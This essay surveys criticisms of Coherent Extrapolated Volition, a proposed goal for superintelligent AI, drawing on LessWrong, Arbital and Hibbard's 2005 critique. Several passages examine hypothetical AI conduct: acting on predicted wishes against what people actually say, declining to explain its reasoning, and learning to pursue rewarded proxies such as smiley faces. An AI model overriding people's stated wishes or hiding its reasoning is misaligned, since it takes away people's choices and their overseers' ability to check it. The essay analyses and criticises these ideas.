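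In December 2010, after a LessWrong user said that running CEV on all of humanity was frightening, Yudkowsky replied that he looked favourably on giving a veto to donors to the Singularity Institute. The AI would combine the donors' extrapolated wishes, weighted by the percentage of income each had given or by some other measure of effort. The result could stop the process but not alter it. The proposal was Yudkowsky's own, though he said that his colleague Michael Vassar usually raised such worries inside the institute. One reader asked whether the weighting would reward people for lowering their incomes.

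The Arbital article turns this into a procedure. The AI extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the project's contributors and asks them only whether the first result is acceptable. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore the welfare and wishes of others if given unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and if they still object, the AI shuts down. To prevent bargaining, the AI keeps the extrapolated public from considering the vote and stops the contributors from rejecting a tolerable result in the hope of a better one.

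Yudkowsky defends the second round as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others can hardly complain when the builders disregard them. But this abandons the 2004 position that programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else, and it excludes people's worst impulses on grounds the builders chose. The final shutdown may also be hard to use. A commenter on *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post ASI futures* pointed out that a laboratory with close rivals could not risk stopping there.

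### Wishes about other people

Thomas Cederborg objects that many of people's strongest wishes are about what should happen to someone else, and CEV gives that person no special say over those wishes. Weights and vetoes do not address this problem. He regards a group and the individuals in it as different kinds of thing, so an AI that helps humanity might treat particular humans terribly.

His clearest case concerns Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which the Arbital article had borrowed to settle conflicts. Delegates for each view bargain over what to do, and if they fail to agree, they draw lots and the winner becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, who value hell at −100, an ordinary dictator's world at +1 and an empty future at 0. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would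 be slightly better off handing over the entire future in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. In a 2023 note on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point, and said that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't fit to build CEV.

Cederborg thinks changing the lottery isn't enough. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, he argued that the danger comes from people who sincerely mean well, and referred readers to his post "A problem with the most recently published version of CEV". In the outcome he describes, the bargaining rules give a few people who want to hurt others so much power that the AI builds billions of places, each designed to hurt one heretic. He sees a similar danger in any AI that does what a group wants, so he wants the starting procedure to give every individual meaningful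 influence over whether the AI adopts wishes that refer to her. He argues that a shutdown switch can't replace this influence, because the switch can fail and because designers could attach one to any goal, good or bad.

A defender replied that CEV means whatever correctly answers the question, so a version that tortures heretics isn't CEV. The defender suggested that the right version might let each person's values count most within their own boundaries, much as property and national borders do now. Cederborg answered that someone could defend any goal this way by blaming each bad result on the current description of it. He is right, and by suggesting boundaries the defender concedes much of what he wants. Another commenter questioned Cederborg's sharp distinction between groups and individuals, arguing that a person's wishes depend on her friends, whose wishes depend on their own friends,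 so nobody could extrapolate her wishes in isolation.

Christian Rovner had raised an earlier form of the objection in 2004, when he told Yudkowsky that a majority shouldn't be able to coerce people who only wanted power over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could later give individuals control over their own lives, but that starting with individual control would be irreversible, and he wasn't sure enough of libertarianism to make that choice for humanity. Infants were his main example. A six-month-old extrapolated strictly on its own might not want to become an adult human, and its parents would have no say.

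Cederborg's demand is narrower than Rovner's, since influence over wishes that refer to you needn't amount to a veto, and an infant could have that influence without losing its parents. Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that the collective would be willing to give the power back. In Cederborg's case, people who want to hurt the heretics already control the outcome under the bargaining rules, and the heretics, though they number in the billions, could not take that control back.

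## Acting on predicted wishes, and whether the plan could work

Even if the AI correctly predicts people's improved wishes, and those wishes agree, it could be wrong to act on them while the real people are saying something else. The commenter in the November 2010 thread who preferred negotiation made this objection about the conquest of death, which an AI following CEV might pursue even if most people gave it a low priority.

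The commenter found this frightening, and thought that an AI that doesn't understand why people care so little about ending death should tell them so and ask why. If it needed to know what people would want in 1,000 years, it should wait 1,000 years and ask, because their answer would be better informed than any prediction.

A defender of CEV, who wanted the AI to simulate people's education instead of providing it, replied that someone who had been educated might wish the AI had started at once. This is a serious point, because about 60 million people die each year. If the AI spent ten years explaining first, some 600 million people would die in the meantime, and nobody could then ask them what they wanted.

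But asking people provides a check that simulating them does not. If the AI explains its case and people still disagree, they have some evidence that its prediction was wrong. The check is imperfect, since an AI that can predict people well can also choose the explanation most likely to persuade them, but they can still refuse.

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought CEV would harm people even by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they would consult their extrapolated selves instead of inventing their own philosophies. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". He also doubted that warnings were enough. He thought that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish, but granted it once he told it to stop talking back, would be little better than shooting him. That is a good reason to refuse a deadly request, but people who rank the conquest of death low have not made one,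 and the AI would be starting a project they had turned down.

### Mistakes about means and changes of ends

The defender relied on the diamond example, in which Fred asks for box A without knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky described Fred's mistake in four ways. Fred would be disappointed with box A, he would later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B if he had known that one fact. All four descriptions are true of the boxes, but when the question is about death, some can be true while others are false.

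A man might say that 85 years are enough for him. If he assumes that living longer means decades of frailty, he may be making Fred's kind of mistake, and a fact could change his mind. But if he thinks that a good life has an end and that the old should make way for the young, he isn't making that mistake. If the AI kept him alive anyway, he might be delighted at 200 and relieved that nobody had listened to him. Keeping him alive would then pass Yudkowsky's second test, but his relief wouldn't show that at 85 he had wanted to live longer.

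Knowing what someone wants also doesn't settle how to help. In the diamond example, Yudkowsky's options included advising Fred to ask for box B, letting him look inside, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him learn from his mistake. Similarly, an AI could develop a treatment for ageing and let each person decide whether to take it. One LessWrong commenter expected people to agree on non-interference more readily than on abolishing death, and noted that non-interference would still let people who wanted immortality pursue it. Leaving the choice to individuals would protect the man of 85, though the AI would still be setting humanity's priorities against people's stated wishes.

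### The hunter-gatherer and the computer scientist

In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), the LessWrong user Alexander Kruel took the problem of ends further, arguing that people have no set of values that they "really" want, only the values their circumstances give them. He compared a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who studies Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The scientist wants to know whether a large enough random grid would eventually go completely dark, a question the hunter-gatherer wouldn't think worth asking. But with a different upbringing, the hunter-gatherer might have become a vegetarian mathematician.

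He also argued that learning can replace goals as well as serve them. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Someone who would have cooperated studies game theory and decides to betray. Kruel asked whether studying had helped this person reach a goal or deleted one. A reader answered that the student was merely confused, because game theory gives people no reason to betray a player they care about.

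Another reply addressed Kruel's remark that you wouldn't watch a film you already knew. The AI asks the extrapolated person what their earlier, more ignorant self should want, not what they want now, and people happily recommend films they don't want to see again. This answers several of Kruel's examples but leaves open what kind of advice the better-informed self should give. The computer scientist could serve the hunter-gatherer's ends by telling him where the deer will be this winter, or serve the scientist's own ends by telling him to give up hunting and learn mathematics.

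One reader thought the two men were less different than they looked, since a mathematician may also want status. Hunting and mathematics would then be two means to the same end. This argument applies to the ambition to be chief, but not to the vegetarian's refusal to kill animals.

Kruel also worried that an AI able to find any answer people wanted would make research pointless. A Nobel prize would mean little if humanity could have asked a machine for the answer, and any problems left would be artificial ones that people had chosen to solve the slow way. A reader replied that the AI could stop taking requests, or could refuse to solve one problem until humanity had solved another. The second problem would still be artificial, but the AI would have created it and people would have no choice in the matter.

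In the same discussion, someone imagined humans designing a utopia for dogs. The designers would remove the dogs' urge to dominate one another, although a dog actually wants to be the top dog and gorge on raw meat. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. A reader warned against treating this lack of complaint as proof that they would have chosen the utopia, and the same warning applies to the man of 85.

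### Specifying the goal by hand

If extrapolation is this hard to justify, a designer might look for a way to avoid it, and Wei Dai suggested one in the January 2010 post he linked in the thread. He accepted that human values are complex, meaning they don't reduce to one rule or a few. Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives the usual reason for caution. An AI that cared about happiness but not freedom would do best by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. But Dai questioned the further assumption that an AI with complex values must create a complex future.

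He imagined an alien that has all the values of a typical human but also wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", a goal it values orders of magnitude more than all its others. As long as it can't do this, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it passes its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes rather simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as a human's.

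Dai thought humans might resemble the alien in that most of their desires may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, while a few keep growing with whatever is available. Those few would shape most of the future. If so, programmers might obtain almost everything people want by "manually" giving an AI only the values that scale with resources, without any extrapolation.

Suppose there are a million galaxies and a person has ten values. Nine of them are worth 10 points each if at least one galaxy is devoted to each, and extra galaxies add nothing. The tenth is worth one point for every galaxy devoted to it.

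- An AI with all ten values scores 90 points from nine galaxies and 999,991 from the rest, a total of 1,000,081.
- An AI with only the tenth value scores 1,000,000, which is 81 points less, or about 0.008 per cent.
- An attempt at CEV with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would lose about 10,000 points on average.

On these numbers, leaving out nine-tenths of a person's values is far safer than trying to extrapolate them. Dai didn't claim that the real numbers looked like this. He said he was unsure which of his own values would scale, and proposed comparing the two kinds of loss before choosing a plan.

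The sum also depends on Dai's stated assumption that the values can be added together. Suppose the tenth value counts only in proportion to how free people are, so that the score is g × f, where g is the number of galaxies and f is a degree of freedom between 0 and 1. An AI that ignores freedom may leave f at 0, and a million galaxies are then worth nothing. The programmers would have to include freedom even though it doesn't scale, as well as any value that an AI could violate on a large scale. For example, a dislike of suffering might need few resources to satisfy, but an AI that ignored it could create suffering in every galaxy.

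Dai hesitated a little before posting the argument, because underestimating the complexity of values was arguably the greater danger and someone might use his post to defend "their 'One Great Moral Principle'". His plan would also bring back the problem Yudkowsky had designed CEV to avoid, since programmers who chose the wrong values might not be able to correct them later.

Much of the discussion under the post concerned the opposite mistake, assuming that a complex outcome needs a complex goal. One reader pointed out that winning at Go is a simple aim that leads to elaborate programs, and that even filling the universe with orgasmium would require interstellar travel and nuclear fusion. Others replied that Kolmogorov complexity, the technical measure, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A program could list every possible outcome, score each one and choose the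 best, so the chosen outcome can't be more complex than the list and the scoring rule combined, apart from a constant. In this sense a simple goal always has a simple solution, however much machinery it takes to build. One participant added that the complexity that matters to human morality is that of conscious minds and their societies, and that an AI with a simple goal could build billions of starships without producing any of it.

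In a related exchange, a participant argued that evolution had left so many accidental complications in humans that nobody should expect to find a simple goal underneath. The reply was that some of these complications, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome, have nothing to do with what people value. That is true, but programmers would still need a way to tell which complications they can ignore.

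### Nine scientific problems and a political one

In February 2010, a LessWrong commenter argued that the strongest objection to CEV was the number of "scientific miracles" it needed. None was strictly impossible, the commenter said, but each was a profound problem in computer science or philosophy. Several concerned the AI itself, which would have to predict the result of human deliberation without creating a conscious person, extract concepts from a scanned brain and define its own goals in terms of them, and rewrite itself without letting those goals drift. It would also need to solve philosophical problems that its designers couldn't conceive of.

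Other items were problems in ethics that the designers would have to solve or turn into code. They included the ontology problem, roughly the question of what moral terms refer to, and how to combine different people's preferences. The commenter also asked for a formal version of reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Someone would have to decide which people to include. Everything would have to work the first time, since nobody could test the whole superintelligence in advance. If major powers took an interest, their leaders would have to agree on how to weight the result without starting a nuclear war.

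Defenders had partial answers. One thought that the rules for combining preferences and a formal reflective equilibrium needed only a reasonable starting version, which the AI could then improve. Another suggested that a complete understanding of the mind might leave few philosophical problems unsolved, because such problems are usually easy once people know the exact method for solving them. The same respondent said that every plan for superintelligence has to work without a full test. Designers could still build in test cases, warning signs and human checks.

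The critic disagreed about testing, arguing that if researchers started with uploads (software copies of human brains), they could run one at normal speed and then gradually increase the number and speed. Another LessWrong commenter similarly argued for improving human intelligence slowly, in small steps, and called CEV "more a leap of faith". In 2004, Samantha Atkins had asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. He replied that he saw CEV as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up.

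Yudkowsky had also considered that simulated people might be conscious. He said he could imagine other people without creating new ones in his head, so some prediction must be possible without simulating a person. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well the AI could predict any individual, but groups are easier to predict. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on something without knowing how each person would decide. He thought such predictions might be enough for what he called emergency first aid. But he worried that the ban could bias the results, or keep the AI from predicting what people would think about conscious simulations themselves, and he told readers to ask him again in a year.

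His own safeguard was a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He saw a problem with this too, since most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thought something about any good future was bound to horrify us. The Last Judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster on the first attempt, much as the AI would have to under the February list.

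By 2010, one critic had counted only two papers on CEV in six years. The critic expected AI in about thirty years and concluded that humanity was doomed at this rate. A defender answered that the Singularity Institute was small and that Yudkowsky had spent nearly four years writing about rationality instead of doing research. That answer explains the slow progress but doesn't solve any of the nine problems.

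### Hibbard on politics and the AI's education

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had raised two different practical problems in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). One was political. He read Yudkowsky as telling people to ignore the politics of AI design, which left them relying on the Singularity Institute to build the first true AI. Hibbard thought the institute had little chance against Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did win, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who received official threats in 1977 after applying to patent an encryption device.

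Hibbard's reading is a little unfair. In the passage he attacked, Yudkowsky argued that careless builders would destroy the world whatever their politics, so a builder's technical competence mattered more than their intentions. But Hibbard was right about the competition, since large companies, including Google, now lead the field. He also noticed that the safe shutdown, in which the AI switches itself off if it discovers that human wishes don't agree, does nothing to stop another group from building an AI with a worse goal.

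In his other objection, Hibbard asked what values would guide the AI while it learned, since only a very intelligent AI could work out what humanity would want. Human brains and evolution both rely heavily on reinforcement, which strengthens whatever brings reward, and he doubted that anyone could build an efficient intelligence without it. But reinforcement requires something to reward, and CEV can't supply that until the AI has done most of its learning.

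Yudkowsky's paper contains part of an answer. He wanted to define extrapolated volition so exactly that identifying it would be a question of fact, like which box holds a diamond. An AI could then aim at humanity's volition from the beginning while knowing very little about it, and a young AI that got confused would call a programmer. This gives the AI a goal but leaves open how to train a system to pursue it instead of whatever earned rewards during training.

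Hibbard's alternative was an AI that recognises human happiness and unhappiness and combines them across everyone, giving extra weight to unhappiness and to the distant future. It would keep interacting with people as it learned. The plan would settle nothing in advance, so it was close to what the thread's critic wanted. Yudkowsky had dismissed such plans with the example of an AI that covers the solar system in smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence could surely tell a human being from a drawing. That is true, but Yudkowsky was worried about the AI's goals, and an AI that knows the difference may still have learned to pursue the drawings.

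### Too vague to be wrong

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who was then working on the theory behind CEV, posted the start of a planned book to LessWrong and said a later chapter would cover objections. A reader asked him for a concrete case in which CEV would fail and another procedure would do better. Another reader objected that CEV was too vague for anyone to describe such a case. CEV means whatever people would want if they knew more, so a defender can respond to any example of a bad outcome by changing what "knew more" involves.

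Another critic argued that a theory of CEV would have to say what CEV is supposed to achieve, propose a mechanism, and show that the mechanism could achieve it. The critic compared this to answering someone who doubts that natural selection is strong enough to produce complex organisms. A good answer would show that genes are discrete units and that, given how organisms inherit them, selection is mathematically strong enough. A bad answer would be that evolution makes organisms evolve, so anything that doesn't isn't evolution. The critic thought defenders of CEV were giving the second kind of answer.

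Muehlhauser conceded much of this in *Beginning resources for CEV research* (2011). He pointed to philosophers' work on what a fully informed person would want, but called it only marginally relevant and said researchers would have to create a whole new literature on extrapolation methods. A commenter there would call CEV only a partial plan until someone gave at least a rough method for combining people's wishes, because without one "the outcome is basically undefined".

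Yudkowsky had limited how far designers could adjust the definition of "want". If the first reasonable meaning produced no agreement, they could try others from a small set, but they could look only for coherence, not for results they liked. In his example, they would vary how far to extrapolate and choose between two orders of evaluation. If neither produced agreement, the AI would report that humanity didn't want anything in this sense. So CEV could fail a test once somebody had written the procedure. The 2011 complaint is right about the version people were arguing over, because that version had no procedure to test.

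### Would CEV listen to its critics?

One commenter on Muehlhauser's list had a general answer for people who imagine CEV doing something terrible, which was that CEV extrapolates their minds, including their reasons for objecting, and so will take those reasons into account. The commenter believed that much of the confusion about CEV came from missing this. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2004, when he said that the AI follows the part of you that recoils when you picture a horrible outcome. He thought the built-in shutdown would even cover people who didn't want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul.

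This answers some of the objections in the thread well. If nearly everyone would still insist, after long reflection, on an AI that asks before it acts, then CEV should produce one. If people would still rather make their own discoveries, CEV should produce an AI that leaves discoveries to Kruel's scientists.

A critic replied that the defence assumes CEV works as intended and that the intention was right, which is what the two sides are arguing about. Somebody designs the procedure, and it could be the wrong thing to build. Its defenders therefore have to explain how it would recognise sound objections and distinguish them from the unsound ones it is supposed to ignore, which nobody had done.

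The defender then narrowed the claim to people who accept for the sake of argument that CEV works as written, but who still imagine it doing something horrible without counting their own horror as evidence that it wouldn't. Another participant said CEV could still fail to act on an objection if the AI didn't scan anyone who held it, or if the objection lost in whatever vote settles disagreements between people. The defender accepted both points.

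The defence therefore covers objections to what CEV might choose, provided that enough people would share them on reflection, but it can't cover errors in the prediction itself. If the AI wrongly concludes that the thread's critic would be content with being overruled, it leaves the critic's real objection out of its calculation.
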